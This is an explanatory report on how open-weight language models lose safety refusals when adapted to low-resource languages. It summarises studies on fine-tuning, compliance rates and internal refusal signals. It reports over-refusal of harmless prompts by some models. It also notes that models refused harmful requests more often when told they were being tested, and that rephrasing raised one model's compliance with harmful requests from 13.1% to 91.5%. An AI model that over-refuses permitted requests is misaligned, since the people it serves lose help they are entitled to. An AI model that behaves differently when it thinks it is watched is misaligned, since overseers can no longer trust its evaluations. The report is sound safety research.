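# Keeping safety training intact when open models are adapted to new languages

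## How an open model is trained to refuse and then taught a new language

Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight language model, which are the numbers that determine its output. Most such models work best in English, so universities, companies and volunteers train them further to work in Hausa, Nepali, Javanese and other languages that the originals handle badly. In this report, the upstream developer is the organisation that trained and released the original model, and the adapter is the person or organisation that trains it further for a new language. Upstream developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but the adapter's training can weaken that refusal even when all the new text is harmless. This is an example of safety erosion, which is any loss of safe behaviour caused by later training, intended or not.

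### From raw text to refusal

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the training data and intermediate versions along with the final weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe each stage in *Olmo 3*. First, in pretraining, the version with 7 billion parameters learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it from the web and scientific papers. It then trained on 100 billion tokens focused on mathematics, code and question answering, and on another 50 billion to learn to handle long documents.

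The result is a base model, which continues text and does not consistently refuse harmful requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the Olmo 3 base model the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a standard test set, and a second model judged 39.0% of its answers unsafe. The other 61% were probably not all refusals, because a base model often rambles on from the prompt without giving any useful help, and a judge will rate that as safe.

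Instruction tuning turns the base model into a chat model. In the main step, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to sample prompts. Olmo 3 Instruct used 2,152,112 prompts for this step, of which 110,295 (about 5%) came from three collections of safety examples. Next came direct preference optimisation, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. This step used 259,922 prompts, about 10% of them from the same safety collections. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded good results in chat, mathematics and code. The institute had published an earlier version of this three-step recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024), along with the model saved after each step.

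The safety examples in this process are the model's safety fine-tuning, and most of their effect appears early. On SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe answers was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% in the finished model. The Instruct model started from a sibling trained to reason at length, which scored 8.9%, rather than directly from the base model. On a second test set, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% at the end. So the model lost some of its tendency to refuse during the original developer's own training, before anyone adapted it.

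Adding safety data can lower a model's scores on other tasks, which gives developers a reason to keep its share as low as 5%. In small trials on the previous Olmo model, Ettinger and colleagues compared nine data mixtures. The one with added safety examples had the lowest average score, 27.0 against 29.0 for the plain mixture, and its score on a programming test was 14.0 instead of 23.2.

The institute released Olmo 3 7B Instruct on 20 November 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model.

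### Adaptation by someone else

Within weeks a group at the University of Sheffield and its partners had taught the model Igbo, a language of south-eastern Nigeria. Igbo makes up 0.0007% of Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages, while English makes up 43.8%. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) used continued pretraining, which is more next-token prediction on raw text, now in the target language. They usually train on 200 million tokens per language, roughly one thirty-thousandth of what Olmo 3 was pretrained on.

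That was enough to change the model a good deal. Training all the weights raised its score for translation from English into Igbo from 24.6 to 34.4. Accuracy on Igbo reading questions rose from 32.9% to 38.8%, which is still poor for a four-option test where guessing gives 25%. In English, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 85.3% to 66.6%, and its success in following precise instructions fell from 79.7% to 71.7%. Its score on a set of English safety tests, where higher is safer, hardly changed, going from 78.6% to 77.8%. Adaptation therefore doesn't always erode a model's safety in English, but these tests don't show how the adapted model answers a harmful request in Igbo.

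People who adapt chat models to new languages use raw text because they have little else. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* that the Aya dataset, a multilingual collection of instructions written by people, held only 472 examples in Burmese, while a public web corpus offered about 172,000 Burmese documents. Burmese is a low-resource language in the sense that it has little digital text and far less labelled data for training and testing.

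One way around the shortage is to machine-translate English prompts and answers and fine-tune the model on the result. This is cheap and keeps the question-and-answer form that raw text lacks, but the benefit is inconsistent, and translation errors end up in the training set.

Some languages need vocabulary expansion as well. A model reads and writes text as tokens from a fixed list, and a list built mostly from English text splits Amharic or Burmese words into many fragments. Each fragment takes one step of computation. The original vocabulary of Qwen2.5, a widely used Chinese model family, has about 152,000 entries, but Amharic text still took 3.48 times as many steps as necessary. The extra steps make answers slower and more expensive for the user.

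To add tokens for the new language, the developer builds a token list from text in that language, then picks the most frequent entries that the model lacks, typically 10,000. Each new token's starting vector is the average of the vectors of the old fragments it replaces. The model then learns to use the new tokens through continued pretraining. Languages in Latin script usually gain less, because the existing fragments already fit them better.

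LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, deals with the cost of training. A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the strength of the change. With r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model's behaviour can still change while the original weights stay fixed, because the model computes with W′. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* that refusal drifted under both a strong and a milder LoRA setting.

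Anyone adapting a model must also choose whether to start from the base model or the chat model. The base model has no refusals to lose, but they then have to supply all the instruction and safety training, in a language that may have only a few hundred usable examples. Starting from the chat model avoids that work but risks weakening its existing refusals. A third option is to combine the weights of several models to restore the original's chat behaviour. Sometimes the original developer releases only a chat model. Microsoft did this with Phi-4, citing safety, so anyone who wants Phi-4 in Sinhala has to train on top of its refusals.

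Well-funded adapters can do more. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic models built on the finished chat versions of K2 Horizon. Its developers skipped vocabulary expansion because about a quarter of the text used to train K2 Horizon's tokenizer was already Arabic. They mixed a fixed share of K2 Horizon's training data into the Arabic text and then ran a full round of instruction tuning. But the institute that led this work had also built K2 Horizon, so it had the original training data. Adapters working on Igbo or Kyrgyz rarely have that budget, and the original training data for most open-weight models are not public.

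### Why refusal is easy to lose

Neural networks trained on a new task tend to get worse at old ones, a long-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of refusal as a case of this problem, with safety as the old task and the user's data as the new one.

The reason lies in what training minimises. Write L_new for the model's error on the new data and L_safe for its error on the safety examples it once learned from. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers L_new and contains no term for L_safe. Each step moves the weights a small distance η against the gradient of L_new, and to a first approximation this changes the other error by

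ΔL_safe ≈ −η (g_safe · g_new),

where the two g's are the gradients of the two errors. If they point in broadly the same direction, learning Igbo also improves refusal. If they point in opposed directions, refusal gets worse, and the adapter watching the training curve sees nothing wrong, because the curve shows only L_new. Nothing in the objective rewards refusing.

Continued pretraining on raw text creates another problem because it leaves out the chat template in which the model learned to refuse. The template is a set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. News articles and web pages have no turns, so people adapting a model drop the template at this stage, and the weights adjust to text without it. Refusal may also be shallow to begin with. Latif and colleagues cite evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a model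 that gets past its usual opening apology may go on to help.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless examples weakened its safety. Others have since repeated the result many times. Alssum and colleagues, for example, found that attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral models succeeded more often after the models were trained on school mathematics, sentiment labels for short texts, or code.

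"Forgetting" may still be too strong a word. Hawkins and colleagues point to work suggesting that fine-tuning shifts the internal structures behind safe behaviour without erasing them, and a result from Latif and colleagues fits that view. VibeThinker-3B, a small model that others had tuned for reasoning, gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time. A repair procedure using just 30 training prompts brought this down to 9.9%, slightly below the 10.5% of the model it came from. Thirty prompts seem too few to teach refusal from nothing. However, this was one training run, and the same judge model provided the training signal and scored the final results. The distinction matters to people adapting models because refusal should be far easier to recover if it has been displaced rather than erased.

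### What a compliance rate measures

Most of the evidence on safety erosion is based on the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so lower is safer. (Latif and colleagues use a similar measure called the unsafe rate.) Hawkins and colleagues followed a typical procedure. They machine-translated the 440 English prompts of SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 topics, and had native speakers correct the translations. The model answered in the target language, a translation system translated the answers into English, and a judge model marked each one as compliance or not. The researchers argue that imperfect translation seldom changes the verdict, since one can usually tell from a rough translation whether the model complied.

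Small differences are weak evidence, since 3.0% and 3.9% on a set of 440 prompts are four answers apart. Results also depend on the test. On SORRY-Bench, preference optimisation made Olmo 3 Instruct less safe and reinforcement learning then recovered part of the loss. On the developer's own safety tests, where higher is better, the 7B model's score rose from 89.5 to 89.9 after preference optimisation, then fell to 87.6 after reinforcement learning. Comparing two rates is risky unless the prompts, judge and settings are the same.

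How a request is worded can matter more than any of this. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of harmful requests as first written and with 91.5% under the most effective rephrasing that Latif and colleagues tried. A low compliance rate on plain prompts therefore doesn't show that a model will refuse the same requests when they are reworded.

A model can also appear safer than it is when it fails to answer. VibeThinker-3B finished an answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as refusals would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%. The problem is likely to be worse in a language the model handles poorly, where gibberish and refusal both count as non-compliance.

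A compliance rate also doesn't measure over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score zero, the best possible result. Hawkins and colleagues therefore tested harmless prompts as well, and found that their smallest Qwen model also complied with those less often after fine-tuning. They suggest that its apparent gain in safety may be a sign that the model was breaking down.

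The largest omission is the risk to people who mean no harm, because the test prompts imitate someone who wants to build a bomb. If a farmer asks in Hausa how far to dilute a pesticide, a fluent but wrong answer could poison a family. The compliance rate doesn't measure this kind of error, since the model has no reason to refuse the question.

### Cooperative adapters and attackers

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) distinguish accidental tampering, where a developer adapts a model for a benign purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards, from malicious tampering, where the aim is harmful output. Both may change the weights in similar ways, but they need different remedies because the people involved have different aims.

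Some protections work during fine-tuning, for instance by mixing refusals into the training data, and others repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues focus on protections that the upstream developer builds in before release because, they argue, nobody can enforce the others once the weights are public. This is correct for attackers, because someone who wants a model without refusals will skip any step that preserves them. That leaves tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to the weights.

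A cooperative developer, such as someone building an Igbo assistant for a clinic, wants the model to refuse dangerous requests and will voluntarily use a protective method if it is cheap, documented and not too damaging to the model's Igbo. The method can still be useful even though an attacker could ignore it. The developer's obstacles are practical, such as having no refusal examples in the target language or no money for a second training run.

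The two cases can overlap. Alssum and colleagues distinguish benign data from poisoned data, which mixes a few harmful examples with ordinary ones. An adapter who scrapes the web for scarce text may collect some harmful examples unknowingly. The model then learns to comply with harmful requests, in addition to forgetting its training to refuse them. But the adapter is still cooperative and can filter the data, compare compliance rates before and after training, and withhold a model that fails.

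## Refusal in African and South Asian languages before any adaptation

Adaptation can only preserve refusals that the original model already makes in the target language. Some open-weight models refuse harmful requests in Hindi about as often as in English, while others never refuse anything in Yoruba. A low compliance rate doesn't prove that a model is refusing, because gibberish responses also lower the rate.

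### Indian languages

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging figures. They translated 199 harmful English prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada and gave them to four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Refusal rates ranged from 60% (Qwen2.5-72B in Tamil) to 93% (Gemma 3 27B in Kannada), and averaged 75% in the Indian languages and 78% in English. One of the four, Sarvam-M, is a Mistral model already adapted to Indian languages, and it refused 77% to 80% of the prompts in those languages.

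These rates probably overstate how safe the models are. Gemma refused more harmful prompts in Kannada than in English, but it also refused 14.5% of harmless ones, against 1% in English, so some of its apparent safety was a general tendency to refuse. Garg and colleagues also found that telling the models they were in a safety test raised refusal of harmful requests in Indian languages by 14.4 percentage points. A model that recognises a test may therefore refuse more often during the test than with ordinary users.

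Smaller and older models are much more erratic. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 6,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English on subjects such as caste, religion and health misinformation, and native speakers translated them into each language. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 1.0% for Grok-3 to 49.5% for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. A model's answers to all 12 versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time.

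The 12.8% agreement rate sounds worse than it is, because all 12 labels have to match exactly. If each version independently had an 84% chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. A third of the prompts are also harmless or deliberately ambiguous. In addition, the guidelines let a clear refusal count as "safe" although "refusal" is a separate label, so two identical refusals can register as a disagreement. Among prompts labelled harmful in English, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that a majority of versions also received a harmful label 63.3% of the time, which is still poor but much higher than 12.8%.

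Mistral 7B is the more worrying case for anyone building on a small model. Across all languages, 45.5% of its answers were unsafe, yet in Punjabi it refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts. A model that refuses so many harmless prompts isn't distinguishing them well from harmful ones, so there is little point in preserving its refusal behaviour.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) measured comprehension as well as harm. The researchers assembled 400 harmful English prompts, including 228 new ones about Nigerian politics, ethnic groups and locally available materials, and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Six models answered the prompts, and two native speakers per language judged a 30% sample of the answers, scoring separately whether the model had understood the prompt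 and whether its answer was harmful. The table gives percentages for English, Yoruba and Pidgin, in that order.

| Model | Refused | Harmful answer | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 |
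| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 0 / 8 | 34 / 11 / 46 | 82 / 8 / 50 |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 60 / 25 / 48 | 68 / 28 / 52 |

Judged by harmful answers alone, Qwen3 32B is the safest model in Yoruba, at 1%. But it understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts and refused 1%. Aya 101, a model its developer trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, seems much safer in Yoruba than in English, with 25% harmful answers instead of 60%. Its comprehension fell by about the same proportion, though. Dividing harmful answers by understood prompts gives 88% in English and 89% in Yoruba, so Aya was about equally unsafe in both. (The division is rough. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts while understanding 8%, so some harmful answers came from models that had missed the point.)

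The results in Pidgin are better evidence of weak refusal, because Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English and most of the models understand it fairly well. In Pidgin, Qwen3's rate of harmful answers rose from 13% to 28%, while its comprehension fell from 99% to 87%. Worse comprehension would normally reduce harmful answers, so the more likely explanation is that its safety training worked less well in Pidgin.

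Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and gave harmful answers to 6%, so a model can understand prompts in Yoruba and still refuse harmful ones. However, Gemini is a closed model, and its developer may screen requests with separate filters. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, from such filters or from both. Someone who downloads open weights to adapt them gets only the refusals the model itself has learned.

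Small differences in the table mean little, since each figure is based on about 120 answers. The annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood half the English prompts and 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English prompts, so they may have scored many of its refusals as failures to understand.

### The refusal signal inside the model

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for refusal inside the model instead of judging its answers. They translated an English set of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a localised version of each prompt in more natural phrasing.

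As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers took the average hidden state for harmful English prompts at layer 16, about halfway through the network, and subtracted the average for safe English prompts. Earlier work had linked this difference, d_en, to refusal. They computed the same difference, d_L, for each African language and asked how much of the English one it reproduced:

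retained signal = (d_en · d_L) / (d_en · d_en) × 100%

A value of 100% would mean that harmful Hausa prompts shift the hidden state along the English refusal direction as far as harmful English prompts do. Zero would mean no shift along that direction, and a negative value means a shift in the opposite direction.

The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, for a total of 12 model-language pairs. With literal translations, 11 of the 12 pairs retained less than 10%, and six of those 11 had negative values. Llama in Swahili retained 27%. Localising the prompts had no consistent effect, perhaps because the changes were sometimes slight. In one Swahili request about a fake bank account, the only change was a different word for "fake".

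Oppong and colleagues had no comparison language in which refusal was known to work, so their data don't show how much signal a model needs to refuse. A retained signal under 10% therefore doesn't mean a model refuses a tenth as often as in English. The safe and harmful prompts also came from different collections. For Twi, the safe examples came from a corpus of English–Twi translations, so part of the measured difference between the two sets may reflect the kind of text rather than its harmfulness.

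The researchers also calculated how likely each model was to begin its answer with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent, which is closer to behaviour than the hidden-state measure. The average probability was about 1%. This calculation misses refusals that are worded differently, and the researchers give no English figure for comparison. Its results also agree poorly with the hidden-state measure. Hausa retained almost none of the English signal but had the highest refusal probability, 3.6% on literal prompts, while Swahili's was 0.2%.

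Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmful requests in these languages but don't connect them to refusal, though their own examples leave room for doubt. When asked in Swahili for help finding a buyer for stolen goods, Mistral offered to find one. The paper's main text treats this as clear understanding, but the notes beneath the example describe only limited understanding. When asked in Twi for an offensive joke, Qwen2.5 apologised in French and guessed that the question was in Wolof. The study provides fairly good evidence of a weak refusal signal in these small models, but it can't separate a failure to refuse from a failure to understand.

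### Why English safety training transfers badly

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies chosen from about 1,500 records. Most of the studies that address the question trace poor transfer of safety training to pretraining. A model trained on little Hausa text, for example, represents Hausa poorly, which limits the effect of later safety training. Developers also have little preference data from native speakers, and they often test with prompts translated from English, which miss local harms. African languages have especially few tests of their own. The review cites a case in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people.

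The review collects proposed causes but doesn't test them. Several of its authors also worked on both African studies above, so the three papers are less independent than they appear.

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how often the Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers before and after safety training. Before training, the rates were similar in high-resource and low-resource languages, at 77.4% and 80.4%, excluding irrelevant replies. After fine-tuning on the same safety examples translated into all ten languages, the rate fell to 57.4% in the high-resource languages but only to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. Because the amount of safety data was equal across languages, this difference suggests that the difficulty arose earlier, in pretraining.

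They also tried to close the gap by repeating the safety training on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pretraining. Harmful answers fell by a further 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap stayed the same. Poor machine translation of the safety examples could also explain part of the result.

A 2026 claim that reward models perform at roughly chance level in low-resource languages rests on one weak model from the Llama 2 era, so it doesn't show that current ones are guessing in Hausa or Igbo. A reward model scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, and training with one that guesses would teach the language model nothing. The claim appears in slides by Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The paper behind the slides, *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical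 Guardrails* (2026), gives the accuracy as 49% to 50%, but it synthesises existing work and adds no experiments. That figure comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained one reward model on machine-translated preferences. It picked the better answer 49.4% of the time in low-resource languages and only 63.3% in high-resource ones. An extra training technique raised the low-resource figure to 49.9%.

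### When better comprehension looks like lost refusal

Poor comprehension before adaptation makes it hard to interpret any later change in how a model responds to harmful requests. Suppose a chat model receives 100 harmful requests in a target language. It understands 30, refusing 15 and answering 15, and replies to the other 70 with gibberish. After continued pretraining it understands 90 and still refuses half of those, so it gives 45 harmful answers. The compliance rate has tripled, but the model refuses the same share of the requests it understands.

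Write u for the share of requests the model understands and r for the share of those that it refuses. If only understood requests produce harmful answers, the harmful share is

H = u(1 − r)

and the change from before adaptation (1) to after it (2) splits into two parts:

H₂ − H₁ = (u₂ − u₁)(1 − r₁) + u₂(r₁ − r₂)

The first part comes from better comprehension and the second from safety erosion. If the adapted model had given 60 harmful answers instead of 45, it would have given 45 more than the unadapted model, 30 from comprehension and 15 from erosion. The mistake can also go in the opposite direction, because if training damages the model's grasp of the language, the fall in u can hide lost refusals.

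A sound test therefore has to measure comprehension as well as harm. Shen and colleagues did this by counting irrelevant replies separately. GPT-4 gave relevant replies to 76% of harmful prompts in Hausa, and 32% of those replies were harmful, which is about 24% of all the prompts. Anyanwu and colleagues went further by having native speakers score comprehension and harm separately. Their figures for GPT-4o mini suggest that annotators need a firm rule for scoring refusals, because a plain refusal may show that the model understood the prompt or may be its standard reply to text it can't understand.

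Even a model's refusal rate on only the requests it understands can be misleading, because the requests it understands before adaptation may not be typical. For instance, they may contain English loanwords, which also make refusal more likely. Developers can reduce this problem by comparing refusal rates only on requests that the model understood both before and after adaptation.

For the public, 45 harmful answers are worse than 15 whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the model has lost refusals it used to make, developers adapting it may be able to recover them using the original weights. If it never refused such requests in the target language, restoring the original behaviour won't help, and developers will have to teach it to refuse in that language.

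## Harmless fine-tuning in nine languages

A small amount of harmless training can change how often a chat model refuses requests. The size and direction of the change depend on the model and the language. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on the same harmless examples in nine languages, then sent them harmful requests. After training in Hindi, one small model answered far more harmful English requests than before, and another answered far fewer.

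### The design

The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 English prompts and answers, starting from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and checked by hand that none dealt with harmful subjects. Gemini then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Because the content is the same in every language, differences between the trained models should come mainly from the language and the quality of the translation.

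The six models are Google's Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). The team chose small models because people often fine-tune them for translation or use on phones. They trained each model with LoRA in each of the nine languages, for both one and three passes through the data, using three random seeds for each combination. That makes 6 × 9 × 2 × 3 = 324 models. The six originals and 27 models trained with gentler settings bring the total to 357.

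Each model answered the 440 SORRY-Bench requests in English and, if it had been trained in another language, in that language too. The results below are from models trained for one pass, which showed the clearest effects. A third pass seldom changed the English results much, and after five passes compliance often dropped to zero, probably because the models had stopped working.

### Results in English and in the training language

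The table covers the smallest model in each family. Each cell gives the compliance rate in percent before training, after gentler training, and after training at the study's main setting, which scales LoRA's changes four times as strongly as the gentler training does.

| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 / 44.1 / 65.5 | – |
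| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 / 36.8 / 72.0 | 17.7 / 42.5 / 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 / 44.8 / 76.8 | 16.6 / 43.3 / 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 / 35.0 / 38.4 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 / 42.1 / 49.5 | 13.2 / 25.9 / 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 / 43.0 / 50.5 | 23.0 / 25.3 / 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 / 66.8 / 69.8 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 / 68.6 / 72.5 | 65.7 / 47.9 / 43.0 |
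| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 / 46.0 / 36.5 | 42.3 / 12.6 / 4.8 |

Gemma-3-1B became much less likely to refuse requests after fine-tuning. At the main setting, it complied with 65.5% of English requests after English training and 76.8% after Hindi training. Gentler training still raised the rate by about half, to 44.1% and 44.8%, but the gap between the two training languages shrank to 0.7 points, or about three requests out of 440. For this model, Hindi training was clearly worse than English training only at the stronger main setting.

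After Hindi training at the main setting, Llama-3.2-1B's compliance rose from 34.5% to 50.5% in English but fell from 23.0% to 13.7% in Hindi. In one example, a question in English asked for the most covert place in London for a murder. The original model and all three English-trained versions refused to answer, while all three Chinese-trained versions answered.

The larger models changed less, but Gemma-3-4B shows why testing only in English isn't enough. Its English compliance hardly moved after English training and generally fell after training in other languages, while its compliance in those other training languages rose sharply. After Portuguese training, it complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as the original model had. Models usually start from a lower compliance rate outside English, so a large ratio can mean only a modest number of extra answers. Some of the rise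 may also come from better comprehension. Still, someone adapting this model who tested it only in English would have concluded that it had become safer.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B in any of the languages raised its compliance in English, but compliance in the training language rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. For the other languages, testing only in the training language would have missed the increase in English.

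Qwen3-0.6B became less compliant after training in every language except Chinese. This may be partly due to the breakdown that Hawkins and colleagues suspect, but the model's score on a general knowledge test didn't fall and it still predicted English text normally. It had also complied with 83.2% of harmful English requests before training, so its compliance had little room to rise.

A larger Qwen model shows that compliance with harmful prompts can fall without the model breaking down. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics in English. Its mathematics accuracy rose from 57.7% to 72.8%, while a classifier marked 8.5% of its answers to harmful prompts as harmful, down from 27.0% before training.

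### Why ordinary ability tests miss the change

Knowledge scores alone weren't enough to tell how fine-tuning had affected a model's refusals in this study. Hawkins and colleagues compared compliance with harmful requests to scores on TinyMMLU, a short version of a standard multiple-choice knowledge test, and found that the relationship varied by model. In Gemma-3-1B, and more weakly in Llama-3.2-3B, compliance rose along with the knowledge score. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while the score fell. In Gemma-3-4B and the two Qwen models, compliance generally fell while the score rose or stayed level.

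Two other checks were no better. One was perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, which people adapting models often track during training. Perplexity in the training languages shifted consistently only for Irish, so it did not reveal the problem in Portuguese, where compliance with harmful requests rose most. The other was compliance with harmless requests, which barely changed in Gemma-3-1B while compliance with harmful requests doubled.

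The researchers also tested whether the amount of text available in a language predicts the change in compliance. In Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, compliance in the training language rose more for languages with more online data, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. But these were the two strongest of 12 correlations, each based on only nine languages, and neither would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Poor comprehension of the low-resource languages could also produce this pattern.

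### Drift in the safety direction

To look for a cause inside the models, Hawkins and colleagues gave each one 44 harmful English requests, one per SORRY-Bench topic, and 44 harmless ones. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each request. The safety direction, v, is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, as in Oppong and colleagues' study of African languages. Here the quantity of interest is how far training moves it:

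Δv = v_tuned − v_original

The team measured this drift at a layer four-fifths of the way through each network, because the hidden states of tuned and original models had usually diverged most by that point. Since Δv is a list of a thousand or more numbers, they used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the tuned models differed most from one another, which accounted for 65% to 78% of the variation. They defined the size of the drift as the distance between the tuned model and the original in the plane of these two directions.

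The tuned Llama models that drifted least showed the largest rise in compliance, while those that drifted more stayed closer to their original behaviour. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B refused more often than before tuning when drift was small, and at closer to their original rate when it was larger. Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B showed no consistent pattern.

The researchers suggest that a small update disturbs the boundary between harmful and harmless requests without building a new one, so more requests become ambiguous to the model. Llama tends to answer ambiguous requests, while Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B tend to refuse them. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational because the team didn't alter the hidden states directly to see whether behaviour changed. The explanation also doesn't cover why the model families have different defaults.

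English may be responsible for much of the pattern. In five of the six models, English training produced the largest drift but often left compliance closest to where it started. With only nine training languages, a single outlier can create a correlation. The relationship also can't hold at very small drifts, because a model with no drift is the original model. In Llama, compliance must therefore rise as drift increases from zero before it falls again, and the analysis doesn't measure that rise. Because all 88 requests were in English, the drift can't explain what happened to refusal in Hindi or Portuguese.

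In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a model's weights and found that refusal broke down before general usefulness did. This supports one part of the explanation, since refusal does seem to be fragile under small disturbances. But they also found that the model answered more harmful requests the further its weights moved from the original during fine-tuning, which complicates another part. Hawkins's team measured distance between hidden states rather than weights, so both results can be right. Still, someone adapting a model shouldn't conclude from the Llama pattern that heavier training is safer.

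### How far the results reach

The most obvious objection to the headline figures is that they come from strong training settings. Early in LoRA training, the weights move roughly in proportion to the scaling ratio α/r times the learning rate, which is the size of each training step. Hawkins and colleagues used a ratio of 8 and a learning rate of 0.00005, which multiply to 0.0004. Their gentler setting, with a ratio of 2, gives 0.0001. Unsloth's *LoRA fine-tuning Hyperparameters Guide*, the manual for the software library they used, recommends a ratio of 1 or 2 and a learning rate of 0.0002, for a product of 0.0002 to 0.0004.

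By that measure, the main setting is only at the top of the normal range. However, the study kept the learning rate constant, while Unsloth recommends lowering it during training, which would roughly halve the average. After adjusting for this, the main setting is about twice the top of the recommended range and the gentler one is at the bottom. The gentler setting's results are therefore the better guide to ordinary practice, and Gemma-3-1B still goes from 30.2% to about 44% under that setting.

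Choosing training settings carefully can prevent much of the damage. When Kim and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B on Dolly, the model answered 16.0% of harmful prompts. With a better learning rate, batch size and similar settings, it answered 4.6%, and its score for following instructions rose slightly. The same approach cut the rate in Qwen2.5 3B from 63.5% to 13.3%, but also made the model less willing to answer harmless prompts.

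The choice of data also mattered. Training Llama 2 on Dolly or Alpaca, another common instruction set, weakened its refusals, but after training on 50,000 examples from a third set, ORCA, it answered only 0.2% of harmful prompts. The nine-language study used a single set of examples modelled on Dolly, so we can't tell from it how much of the effect comes from that kind of data. Kim and colleagues worked only in English, and nobody has yet shown that their settings protect refusals in Hindi or Tagalog.

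Model size is another limit. Hawkins and colleagues ran a smaller trial on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using English and Hindi data and the gentler setting. Llama's English compliance rose and Qwen's fell, as in the smaller versions. But Llama's rise was greater after English training than after Hindi training, the reverse of the 1-billion-parameter result. The differences between model families seem to persist at larger sizes, but the extra damage from training in another language may not.

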